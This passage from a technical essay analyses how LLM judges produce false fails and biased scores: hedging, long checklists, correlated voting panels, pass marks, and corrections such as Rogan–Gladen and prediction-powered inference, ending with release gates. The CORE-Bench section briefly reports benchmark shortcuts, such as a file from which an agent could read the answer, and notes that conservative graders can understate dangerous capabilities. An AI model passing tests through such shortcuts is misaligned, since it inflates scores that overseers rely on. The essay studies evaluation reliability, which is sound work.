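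Remarks about the work can have a similar effect, even when the judge isn't told to be strict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges of AI agents by adding a claim that the agent had done either badly or well. On four of five datasets, the claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than the claim of success did. On a set of search tasks, the claim of failure overturned 53% of correct verdicts and the claim of success 14%. On SWE-bench Verified, the claim of failure overturned only 21%, while the claim of success overturned 36%.

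Context can also make a judge less strict. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) placed a record of an earlier audit and repair before the work to be checked. False alarms fell in all 15 combinations of model and wording, but the judges did not get detectably better at telling correct work from faulty work. A hand audit of the false alarms that disappeared suggested that the change helped in that setting. Still, a judge that raises fewer false alarms without getting better at this distinction will usually miss more real errors.

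### Problems the judge cannot solve

A judge without a reference answer often solves the problem itself and compares answers. If its own answer is wrong, a correct one looks like a mistake. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 15 language models that each solved problems and judged solutions. The study used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems, and measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

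Recall fell steadily as problems got harder, while the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues then used a language model to look for mistakes in the judges' written reasoning. On hard problems, 39.1% of false fails contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. They call this a large driving factor, which seems reasonable, though it leaves most false fails unexplained.

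A simple model shows why harder problems would lower a judge's recall but barely change its false-pass rate. In this model, the judge solves the problem itself and passes an answer only if it matches its own. Its recall is the chance that it solves the problem correctly. It passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, which might happen one time in ten when its own answer is wrong.

| Chance that the judge solves the problem | Recall | False-pass rate |
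|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% | 8% |

This judge would look very conservative on hard problems without requiring any extra evidence. It fails to recognize correct answers to problems it can't solve, and lowering the pass mark would not help, because it may have high confidence in its own wrong answer.

Real judges do more than compare answers, and many pass far more wrong answers than this model predicts, especially when a strong model wrote them. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models tend to carry an early mistake through a consistent argument, whereas weaker ones contradict themselves and make errors that are easier to spot. This probably explains why judges pass more of the stronger models' wrong answers. A judge can therefore fail correct answers to hard problems and still pass wrong ones that are consistently argued.

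Using a stronger judge helped on problems of medium difficulty, where judging accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the judge's ability to solve problems. It helped little on problems that the models solved only 10% to 30% of the time. On those, accuracy in mathematics, with good and bad answers weighted equally, levelled off at about 65%, and accuracy in the other two subjects stayed flat. Newer models can solve many problems that these could not, but the same limit should apply wherever the work is beyond the judge's ability.

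A judge that is given a verified answer doesn't have to solve the problem itself. The judges that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested had verified answers, which probably explains much of their 96.5% accuracy on such difficult questions. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers took the judges' own verdict as the correct label whenever at least 90% of the judge designs agreed, so an error that nearly all the judges shared would count as correct.

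Longer reasoning is a less reliable remedy. Laddha and colleagues gave judges the correct answer and compared their verdicts of at most 10 tokens (short pieces of text) with their verdicts after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. On mathematics, the quick verdict was more accurate for 8 of 13 judges, while on general questions reasoning was more accurate for 8 of 13. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6% on a test of what pronouns refer to. These accuracy figures don't show whether the extra errors were false fails.

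### Answers that sound unsure

Some judges have marked down correct answers for sounding uncertain. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took answers to factual questions and used GPT-4o to add phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", without changing the facts. Human annotators checked the edited answers. Five judges then compared both versions with a reference answer. These are the results for 844 correct and 156 incorrect answers originally written by GPT-4.

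| Judge | Recall, plain | Recall, hedged | False-pass rate, plain | False-pass rate, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Hedging moved GPT-4o's c from −0.3 to 0.3, turning it from a lenient judge into a conservative one. It also made GPT-4o less accurate, lowering its d' from about 2.4 to 1.8. GPT-4 Turbo moved slightly the other way. Hedging barely affected human judges, who were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones.

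The researchers tried changing the judges' prompts, which helped but did not solve the problem. An evaluator could instead remove the hedges before judging. Results from the plain versions suggest that GPT-4o would then pass about 160 more of the 844 correct answers and 10 more of the 156 incorrect ones. That is a good result when only the facts matter. If the evaluation is also meant to reward a system for admitting doubt, removing the hedges removes part of what the judge should assess.

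These results are mainly of historical interest. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on current judges, and these five differ too much from one another to support a guess about newer ones.

### Requirements that multiply

Some evaluations pass an answer only if it meets every criterion on a list. A judge that is accurate on each criterion can still fail many of the good answers, because it has many chances to make a mistake. If the judge credits each met criterion with probability r and its errors are independent, an answer that meets all k criteria passes with probability r^k.

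| Chance of crediting a met criterion | 1 criterion | 5 criteria | 10 criteria | 20 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

If a judge credits each of ten met criteria 95% of the time, and its misses are independent, a perfect answer gets credit for all ten and passes only about 60% of the time. The pass rate rises to 95% if the misses all fall on the same answers, perhaps because those answers are oddly worded, and drops to 50% if no two misses fall on the same answer.

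A real judge can be well below 95%. Hu and colleagues tested a judge of group-chat replies that credited 67% of the grounding criteria annotators considered met. At that rate, a reply that met three such criteria would get full credit about 30% of the time if the errors were independent. The two-phase prompt for code also asks whether a program meets every essential obligation, which may be one reason GPT-4o's recall fell on MBPP. That is a guess, because Jin and Chen did not test the effect of the number of obligations separately.

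The long list gives little protection against answers that are nearly good enough. Suppose the judge wrongly credits an unmet criterion 20% of the time. An answer that fails the only criterion then passes 20% of the time, and an answer that fails one criterion but meets nine others still passes 13% of the time. Going from one criterion to ten lowers recall by 35 points and the false-pass rate for these answers by 7.

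There are several ways to win back recall, and their costs differ greatly.

| Rule | A perfect answer passes | An answer that misses one criterion passes |
|---|---|---|
| All ten criteria | 60% | 13% |
| Any nine of the ten | 91% | 69% |
| Only three essential criteria, one of them unmet | 86% | 18% |
| All ten, with met criteria credited 99% of the time | 90% | 18% |

If every criterion matters, passing an answer when the judge finds nine out of ten is a bad remedy, because most answers that really lack one will pass. Dropping criteria that don't matter does much less harm, as does making the remaining ones easier to recognise. For the group-chat judge, stating that paraphrases count might be a sensible first step.

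### Judges that must agree

Evaluators sometimes combine several judges, and the voting rule then acts as a criterion. Suppose there are n judges and the work fails if at least v of them fail it. If each judge passes an item with probability p and they err independently, the panel passes it with probability

P = Σ C(n, i)(1 − p)^i p^(n−i), for i from 0 to v − 1

Here i is the number of judges who fail the item, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose them. Setting p to the judges' recall gives the panel's recall, and setting it to their false-pass rate gives the panel's false-pass rate. Requiring a unanimous pass means v = 1. With five judges, a majority vote means v = 3. The minority veto here means v = 2, so two judges are enough to fail the item.

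The table uses five judges, each with a recall of 90% and a false-pass rate of 20%. In the last two columns, all five give the same verdict on half the items and err independently on the rest. Each judge's own error rates stay the same.

| Rule | Recall, independent errors | False-pass rate, independent errors | Recall, half shared | False-pass rate, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five must pass | 59% | 0.03% | 75% | 10% |
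| Two can veto | 92% | 0.7% | 91% | 10% |
| Majority | 99% | 6% | 95% | 13% |

With independent errors, the veto removes nearly all the false passes and has better recall than a single judge. With shared errors, no voting rule can get the false-pass rate below 10%, because the five judges are effectively one judge on half of the items. Unanimity is then a particularly bad choice, since its recall is 16 points lower than the veto's and it prevents hardly any more false passes.

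Shared errors are common in practice. Laddha and colleagues formed every possible three-judge panel from their five best judges, whose accuracy was around 89%. If the judges' errors were independent, a majority vote of three would be about 97% accurate, but the panels gained only 0.06% over the best single judge. Some of the shared error may come from mistakes in the labels, which a program produced by comparing answers. Letting judges criticise one another and revise their verdicts lowered accuracy in every arrangement tested.

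The 14 judges of programming feedback depart from the formula in the same way. If each judge rejected 25% of bad feedback independently, a majority vote would reject about 4% of it and a veto by any four would reject 48%. Jain and colleagues found that the majority vote rejected 19.2% and the veto rejected 30.9%, with a recall of 95.5% for the veto. The votes were therefore correlated, with many judges spotting the same obvious mistakes and missing the same subtle ones.

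An evaluator should therefore choose the voting rule by testing the options on labelled items instead of relying on the formula. A different kind of check, such as running the code, may help more than another language model, because such a check is less likely to repeat the existing judges' mistakes.

### A pass mark that is too high

When a judge gives scores, the simplest cause of false fails is a pass mark set too high. Lowering it recovers the borderline answers first, so what matters is how many of those are good. Under the bell-curve model, the number of good answers for each bad one right at the pass mark is

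e^(d'c) × θ / (1 − θ)

The first part is the ratio of the two curves' heights at the criterion, and the second is the ratio of good to bad work in the batch. For a judge with a d' of 1.9, the formula gives these values.

| c | Good answers recovered per new false pass, 60% of work good | The same, 10% of work good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 21 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| −0.7 | 0.4 | 0.03 |

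When most of the work in a batch is good, lowering the pass mark from 0.7 is worthwhile unless a false pass is more than about six times as harmful as a false fail. When only 10% is good, the same change lets through more than two bad answers for each good one it recovers. No single pass mark is therefore correct for a judge across all batches.

Lowering the pass mark can offset a prompt that biases the judge towards failing answers, and some of the effect of hedging. It doesn't help when a rule-based checker fails to recognise an equivalent expression or when a judge has solved the problem wrongly. Fixing those errors requires a better comparison method for the checker or a verified answer for the judge. Long checklists and voting panels also have a threshold, the number of criteria or votes required, but the quality of the separate verdicts limits how much lowering it helps.

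A fixed pass mark can also become too high when someone changes the judge's prompt or rating scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing the rating scale alone could shift a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Overton's harsh instructions lowered the average coherence mark for one model's explanations from 4.86 to 3.63. If the pass mark were 4, at most 7% of those marks would have been fails before the change and at least 12% after it. Anyone who edits a judge's prompt or scale therefore needs to reset the pass mark using labelled items.

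Judges that return only a verdict have no pass mark, but their instructions can describe one. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave four models a strict and a lenient version of the same safety rules. Moving from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. Ambiguous cases changed more often, but 30% to 68% of the clear cases changed too, whereas a slightly moved threshold should have affected mainly the ambiguous ones. Rewording with effects this large changes what counts as good work, so the evaluator needs new reference labels before counting false passes and false fails again.

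## What the bias does to a reported score

A system's reported score is usually its judged pass rate, p, which has two parts. A share θ of the work is good, and the judge passes a share t of it. The remaining 1 − θ is bad, and the judge passes a share f of that:

p = tθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (t − f)θ

The judge in the table of 200 answers passes 60% of good answers (t) and 5% of bad ones (f). When 60% of the answers are good, its expected score is 38%, which matches its 76 passes out of 200.

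The score rises linearly from f to t as the true share of good work rises from 0% to 100%, so a perfect system would average 60% under this judge. The score also understates improvement, because each 10-point gain in the true share adds only 10(t − f) points, or 5.5 here.

False passes raise the score by f(1 − θ) and false fails lower it by (1 − t)θ. The two cancel when θ equals the crossover described earlier, f / (f + 1 − t). Lee and colleagues use the example of a judge with f = 0.3 and t = 0.9, which puts the crossover at 0.3/0.4, or 75%.

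| True share of good work | Score from the judge with f = 0.3, t = 0.9 | Score from the judge with f = 0.05, t = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 5% |
| 25% | 45% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 60% | 32.5% |
| 75% | 75% | 46.3% |
| 90% | 84% | 54.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 60% |

Lee and colleagues' judge is lenient, but it still scores a system at only 84% when the system is right 90% of the time. The conservative judge understates the accuracy of every system that is right more than 11% of the time.

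### Whether a strict judge gives a safe minimum

Some evaluators treat this understatement as an advantage. Shen argues that because the judge of Java merge conflicts made no false passes in calibration, every pass can be trusted and every score based on it is a lower bound. The judge ruled that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the developer's resolution on 27 of 49 true conflicts (those where the two sets of changes are incompatible), which Shen reports as a floor of about 55%.

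The argument assumes that the judge makes no false passes, that its error rates are the same on the new systems, and that the reference labels are right.

The assumption of no false passes is stronger than the argument needs. A score always lies between the true share and the crossover, so it is too high only when it is below the crossover. That happens when

f > p(1 − t) / (1 − p)

With a score of 55.1% and the calibrated recall of 64.6%, the false-pass rate f would have to exceed 43% for the score to overestimate the true pass rate. In the calibration data, f is at most about 2.7%, or 12% under the most pessimistic assumption about how the cases overlap. If the judge's error rates are similar on the new work, false passes are very unlikely to have made 55% an overestimate.

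It is much less certain that the judge treats the new work the same way. Humans labeled only the older tools' outputs, not the language models' resolutions. If the judge passed 90% of the good resolutions from language models, a false-pass rate of just over 12% would make the score too high. The calibration cases also included false conflicts, which a good tool should be able to merge automatically, and were not limited to Java files, while the score of 27 out of 49 covers only true conflicts in Java.

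The mechanical check mentioned earlier gives some direct evidence that the judge's errors changed. Shen's program put each proposed resolution back into its file, then checked for leftover conflict markers, code that did not parse and duplicate declarations. If it found a fault, it sent the error message to the model, which had up to four retries. Five of the 132 resolutions that the judge later scored still had faults, and the judge passed four of those five.

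This result doesn't establish an 80% false-pass rate on language-model work, because the judge was comparing meaning, not checking syntax. It was also given only the conflict and the two resolutions, so it may have had no way to detect a duplicate elsewhere in the file. But the four passes show that not every pass can be trusted. If all four were among GPT-5.4's 27 passes, removing them would leave 23 and lower the score to 47%. Shen reports the mechanical check as a separate measure and concludes that a language model should not judge whether code is structurally valid.

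Errors in the reference labels would affect the floor less than they would affect estimates of how far the true figure lies above it. If 10 of the 117 resolutions that both the judge and the annotators accepted were bad, the false-pass rate would be about 8%, still far below 43%. If half of the 64 "false fails" were bad work that the annotators had wrongly accepted, recall would be 79% instead of 65%, and the score would still be too low, but by a smaller margin.

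Shen gives a second reason for calling the 55% a lower bound: the judge credits only resolutions that match the developer's, and a different one may be equally good. This largely repeats the first reason, because the 64.6% recall already accounts for desirable resolutions that the judge rejected for differing from the developer's.

Sampling error also matters if the 49 conflicts are meant to represent Java conflicts in general. A score of 27 out of 49 has a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 68%, so even if the judge never made a false pass, the data would support a lower bound of about 41%.

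### Why a lower bound does not protect comparisons

If a judge has the same error rates on two systems, A and B, the gap between their scores is

p_A − p_B = (t − f)(θ_A − θ_B)

The better system still scores higher, but the reported gap is smaller than the true one. GPT-5.4 scores 55.1%, 18 points above the 36.7% of AutoMerge, the strongest of the older tools. If the judge had a recall of 64.6% and no false passes for both systems, the true gap would be 28 points.

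Two lower bounds are not enough to rank the systems, because if GPT-5.4's true score is at least 55% and AutoMerge's is at least 37%, either could be better. If the judge recognized every good resolution from GPT-5.4 but only 64.6% of AutoMerge's, the true scores would be 55% and 57%, and GPT-5.4's lead would disappear. This case is extreme, but there is reason to expect some difference in recognition rates. The mismatched lengths described earlier affected some of the older tools' recorded outputs and may not have affected the language models' outputs.

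AgentRewardBench contains a real example of a reversal. Lù and colleagues compared success rates based on judgments by experts, WebArena's official rules and GPT-4o for the same attempts at WebArena tasks. The last column shows the rules' pass ratio, calculated from the published rates.

| Agent | Experts | Official rules | GPT-4o as judge | Pass ratio of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% | 0.56 |
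| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% | 0.82 |

The rules understated all four agents' scores, so each score was a valid lower bound. But they ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher. The lenient judge also ranked these two agents in the wrong order, though it overstated every agent's score.

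If the rules had made no false passes, they would have reversed the order of this pair whenever their recall for Qwen2.5-VL was more than 1.27 times (42.3/33.3) their recall for GPT-4o. An exact-match rule could easily create that difference if one agent usually answered in full sentences and the other with just a name.

The experts passed 33 of GPT-4o's 78 attempts and 26 of Qwen2.5-VL's 78. A gap of seven could be chance, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o was the better agent in general. The two annotators of GPT-4o's WebArena attempts also disagreed on about one in nine, which would be eight of the 78. But the experts' rankings differed from the rules' rankings on other benchmarks too. On VisualWebArena, where tasks involve images, GPT-4o ranked first according to the experts and Claude ranked first under the rules. On WorkArena++, Qwen2.5-VL ranked first under the rules but third according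 to the experts.

Choosing a judge by its overall quality doesn't solve this. Ilia and Aziz compared seven uncertainty quantifiers, which are methods that assign each answer a confidence so that a user can reject doubtful ones. They scored each quantifier by the chance that it gives a random correct answer higher confidence than a random wrong one. They ranked the quantifiers using human verdicts and then automated ones, and found that judges with similar F1 scores could produce quite different rankings, even when F1 was between 0.8 and 0.9.

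The best quantifiers usually lost the most points when automated judges replaced human verdicts. For Llama 8B's answers to trivia questions, the best quantifier scored 92% under human verdicts. Its score fell by an average of 11 points with judges whose F1 was above 0.7, and by 22 points with middling judges. The worst quantifier scored 69% under human verdicts, and lost 7 points with the better judges and 5 with the middling ones.

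Part of this follows from simple arithmetic. If a judge's errors have nothing to do with the confidence values, they pull each rating A towards 50%, the rating of a useless quantifier:

judged rating − 50% = (precision + share of fails that were deserved − 1) × (A − 50%)

For the judge in the table of 200 answers, the first bracket is 0.947 + 0.613 − 1, or 0.56. A rating of 92% would become about 74%, and 69% would become 61%. The better quantifier's rating falls further but is still higher. On average, the order changes only if the judge's errors are related to the confidence values, for instance if it fails the correct answers that one quantifier rates most highly. F1 doesn't show this because it depends only on the number of errors of each type.

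### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows t and f can solve the formula for p to recover the true share:

θ = (p − f) / (t − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For Lee and colleagues' example judge, the correction changes a score of 60% to (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6, or 50%. In practice t and f are estimates, so Lee and colleagues stress that the correction requires a calibration set with human labels.

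The uncertainty in the corrected score comes from three samples: n judged items, m₁ labelled good items and m₀ labelled bad ones. Its approximate variance is

[p(1 − p)/n + θ²t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (t − f)²

The terms in the top line come from the score, the recall and the false-pass rate. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues make small adjustments to keep the interval reliable when samples are small. In their simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 labels, about 95% of these intervals contained the true value. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except near the crossover.

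For the Java study, p is 27/49, t is 117/181 and f is 0/111. The corrected score is 0.551/0.646, or about 85%, and Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval from about 62% to 100%. About 84% of the variance comes from having only 49 conflicts, so more calibration labels would narrow the interval only slightly. The formula also assumes that the calibration and test items are independent, but both came from the same collection of merge conflicts.

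The 85% depends much more on whether the judge's error rates also apply to language-model resolutions. These are the corrected scores for a reported score of 27 of 49, under different assumptions about how the judge treats those resolutions.

| Assumed recall | Assumed false-pass rate | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0% | 85% |
| 65% | 12% | 82% |
| 90% | 0% | 61% |
| 90% | 10% | 56% |
| 90% | 30% | 42% |

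The interval from 62% to 100% covers only the first case with its sampling error, and the formula can't account for the judge behaving differently on new work. The 49 resolutions are few enough to label by hand, which would settle the question for these conflicts.

Dividing by t − f also magnifies every error in the inputs. The small image judge described earlier passed 39.3% of correct answers and 33.3% of incorrect ones, so its t − f is 0.06. A one-point error in its score would move the corrected score by about 17 points. The correction can even produce impossible values, such as the corrected score of more than 100% that would result from any score above 64.6% from the Java judge. Software normally caps such values at 100%. A result above 100% can occur by chance, or because the judge's recall is higher on the new work than in calibration.

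### Using labels from the same outputs

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating t and f. An evaluator labels a random sample of the outputs being scored, finds how far the judge's pass rate is from the true share in that sample, and adds the difference to the score for all the outputs:

θ = p + (share of labelled items that are good − share of labelled items that the judge passes)

Suppose the judge passes 40% of 5,000 outputs, and the 200 answers in the table are a random labelled sample of them. In the sample, 60% are good but the judge passes 38%. Adding this 22-point difference to the 40% gives an estimate that 62% of the 5,000 outputs are good.

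A tuned version, known as PPI++, gives the judge less influence if its verdicts are not very informative:

θ = share of labelled items that are good + λ(p − share of labelled items that the judge passes)

Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Here, a λ of about 0.54 minimizes the variance and gives an estimate of 61%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large random samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. They also show that no method can do better than the tuned version of prediction-powered inference on pass/fail verdicts without extra assumptions. Their variance formulas give these rough margins of error for the example.

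| Method | Estimate | Margin of error at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 human labels alone | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 64% | ±10.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 62% | ±6.5 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 61% | ±5.7 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than the human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to estimate t and f, not as direct evidence that 60% of a random sample was good. Lee and colleagues compare their correction with human labels alone, assuming an unlimited number of judged items. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad items, the correction is more precise only when that accuracy exceeds about 85%, and then only for some base rates. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models answered better, none of the seven judges they tested met this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did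 on an easier set of comparisons.

But the Rogan–Gladen correction ignores the base rate in the labelled sample, which is an advantage when that sample has a different mix of good and bad work from the work being scored. Suppose an evaluator uses the same 200 labels to score a weaker system, and only 10% of that system's work is good. The judge, with the same t and f, passes 10.5%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right answer, 10%. Prediction-powered inference adds 22 points, giving 32.5%, and the tuned version gives about 45%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where they changed the base rate only in the calibration set.

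The choice therefore depends mainly on where the labels come from. Tuned prediction-powered inference is the better method when the labels are for a random sample of the outputs being scored. It also works better when t is close to f, because λ then goes to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. If the labels are for another system's outputs, as in the Java study, only the Rogan–Gladen correction can give a correct estimate, and only if t and f are the same for both systems.

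### Limiting the error rates to a range

With few labels, estimates of t and f can be far off by chance, but an evaluator may still be able to put each within a range. The 95% interval for the Java judge's recall was about 57% to 71%, and its false-pass rate was between 0% and 2.7%. Correcting the 55.1% score with the extremes of both gives a range of 77% to 97%, before allowing for the small number of conflicts.

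Minghe Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) developed a fuller version of this idea in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. (Bowen Shen wrote the merge-conflict study.) The 2026 method finds the values of θ, t and f that best fit all the data, including items that only the judge has marked, while keeping t and f within set limits. They set these limits from the labelled items, using ranges with a 75% probability of containing each rate. In their paper "positive" means a failure, so their true positive rate is 1 − f in the notation used here and their false positive rate is 1 − t.

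One test of the method estimated how often the language model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe replies, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The mean squared error was about 9% lower than with the best existing methods, a useful but modest gain, roughly what an evaluator would get from 10% more labels. The benefit was largest when labels were scarce. Applying the method separately to groups of items sorted by the judge's confidence reduced the error by more than 30% in some cases.

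If the limits exclude the true rates, the estimate stays biased however much data the evaluator collects, so with enough labels a method without limits does better. A small error in the assumed recall affects the result in proportion to θ, while a small error in the false-pass rate affects it in proportion to 1 − θ. If 85% of the work is good (θ = 0.85), an error in recall matters nearly six times as much as an equal error in the false-pass rate. In a conservative judge, recall is also the rate more likely to be far from its ideal value, which is 100%.

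### Sharing one calibration set between models

Estimating t and f once and using them for every model under comparison saves labeling costs, but the shared Rogan–Gladen correction can't repair a reversed ranking, because it applies the same increasing formula to every score. It also multiplies the gap between two models by 1/(t − f), including any part of the gap caused by the judge having different error rates on the two models.

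*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, had a t − f of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
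|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores ranked the wrong model first. The shared correction more than doubled that error, and its interval clearly excluded the true value. Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. Tuned prediction-powered inference ranked the models correctly, but it overstated Gemma's lead, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. Fiedler also shows that adapting this method to shared calibration turns it into the Rogan–Gladen correction, so switching methods does not avoid the need for labels from each model.

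Fiedler recommends estimating t − f for each model, with intervals, before sharing a calibration set. On biology questions, this check would have clearly revealed the problem. But passing the check is not enough when two models are close in accuracy. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in t − f included zero, so sharing looked acceptable. Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than the other model, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0.

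Separate calibration can repair a ranking if there are enough labels. Lee and colleagues tested this on six models from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the human votes for calibration in each of 100 random splits. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never gave the same order as the human votes, while the corrected scores did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores gave the right order in 86% of splits, but the corrected scores did so in only 46%, because calibrating on so few votes added more noise than the bias it removed. With 40% of the votes used for calibration, the raw scores gave the right order in 61% of splits and the corrected scores in 75%.

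## When a conservative judge guards a release decision

A gate makes a decision depend on a judge's verdict. Some gates check one output at a time. For example, an AI agent's proposed change to a program goes in only if the judge passes it. A conservative judge at this kind of gate keeps out most bad work but also some good work. Other gates check a whole system. For example, a developer runs a new model on a thousand tasks and releases it only if at least 90% of the attempts pass. Here a conservative judge's false fails lower every system's score, so no system may be able to reach a threshold that looks reasonable.

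People often defend a conservative judge on grounds of safety. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots that remember facts about a user bring them up where they don't belong. They checked their judge against human labels on 52 replies and found that it tended to over-flag, which they call "preferable from a safety perspective". Their percentages imply that it passed 24 of 32 acceptable replies (75% recall) and 3 of 20 bad ones (a 15% false-pass rate). This makes the judge slightly conservative, with a c of about 0.2, but knowing the direction of its bias isn't enough to know how many bad replies it will pass.

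The safety argument also depends on four conditions: a pass is what permits release, a false pass does more harm than a false fail, people don't work around false fails, and the judge's error rates stay the same on the next system.

### When "solved" is the dangerous verdict

Developers also test models for capabilities that could do harm, such as breaking into computer systems. A high score on such a test is a reason to hold the model back or add safeguards. The positive verdict is still "solved", so a conservative grader gives it too rarely and the model looks less capable than it is.

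Suppose a developer withholds any model that scores at least 50% on a set of dangerous tasks, and the grader has a recall of 60% and a false-pass rate of 5%. A model that solves 80% of the tasks would score 49%, so the developer would release it. A model would have to solve about 82% of the tasks to be withheld, so a lenient grader is the cautious choice for this test.

In one well-documented case, a grader understated what a model could do, though on a harmless task. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% and later 95%, after a researcher found faults that included a grader rejecting "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…".

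Most of the 53-point jump came from a better scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent, rather than from correcting rigid grading. The benchmark's maintainers give the breakdown in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Switching scaffolds raised the score from 42% to 78%. Regrading eight tasks by hand and dropping one that nobody could reproduce any more raised it to 95%. If the corrected verdicts are right, the automated grader's recall on that run was about 82%.

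To allow for noise, the maintainers ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval around the results. But when all three runs gave the same number, the interval had no width, and a tiny rounding difference counted as a wrong answer. In other cases the agent used a valid method that the maintainers had not expected.

A later audit, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), found faults in both directions. It reports 15 tasks with errors such as wrong reference answers or faulty grading, and 20 with shortcuts, such as a file where an agent could read the answer. Shortcuts let an agent pass without the capability being tested, so its score overstates what it can do, and correcting only the false fails would have left these shortcuts in place.

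Anthropic also mentions a case closer to the tests that inform judgements about risk. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, found that it had instructed agents to reach a stated score on some tasks, while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction lost credit and did worse than models that ignored it.

Anthropic advises reading the transcripts, and suspecting that the task is flawed when a strong model fails every one of many attempts. In a test for dangerous capability, the attempts graded as failures deserve most of that reading, because any capability the grader missed would be there.

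### What each mistake costs

Now take a gate where a pass does permit release. Let q be the probability that a piece of work is good, given everything the judge has seen. Write C_fp for the cost of a false pass and C_ff for the cost of a false fail. Passing the work has an expected cost of (1 − q)C_fp, and failing it has an expected cost of qC_ff. Passing is cheaper when

q > C_fp / (C_fp + C_ff)

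If a false pass and a false fail are equally harmful, the gate should pass anything that is more likely good than bad. If a false pass is nine times as harmful, the gate should pass something only when q, the probability that it is good, is above 90%.

A judge that returns only a verdict gives two values of q, the probability that an answer is correct. After a pass, q is the judge's precision, which is 94.7% in the table of 200 answers. After a fail, it is 48/124, or 38.7%. Following this judge's verdicts is the best policy only if a false pass is between about 0.6 and 18 times as bad as a false fail. If the ratio is higher, even passed answers are too risky to release without another check, and if it is lower, releasing everything would be better.

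That range depends on the share of answers that are good. On the harder batch, where 10% of the answers are good and precision is 57.1%, a pass from this judge is not enough to justify release if a false pass is at least twice as bad as a false fail.

The rule also gives the best criterion for a judge. Under the bell-curve model, lowering the pass mark recovers e^(d′c) × θ/(1 − θ) good answers for each extra bad one. Lowering it is worthwhile until that number falls to the cost ratio, which happens at

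c = [ln(C_fp/C_ff) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / d′

For a judge with a d′ of 1.9, the best values of c are as follows.

| Cost of a false pass, relative to a false fail | 10% of work good | 60% good | 90% good | 97% good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.2 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 times | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

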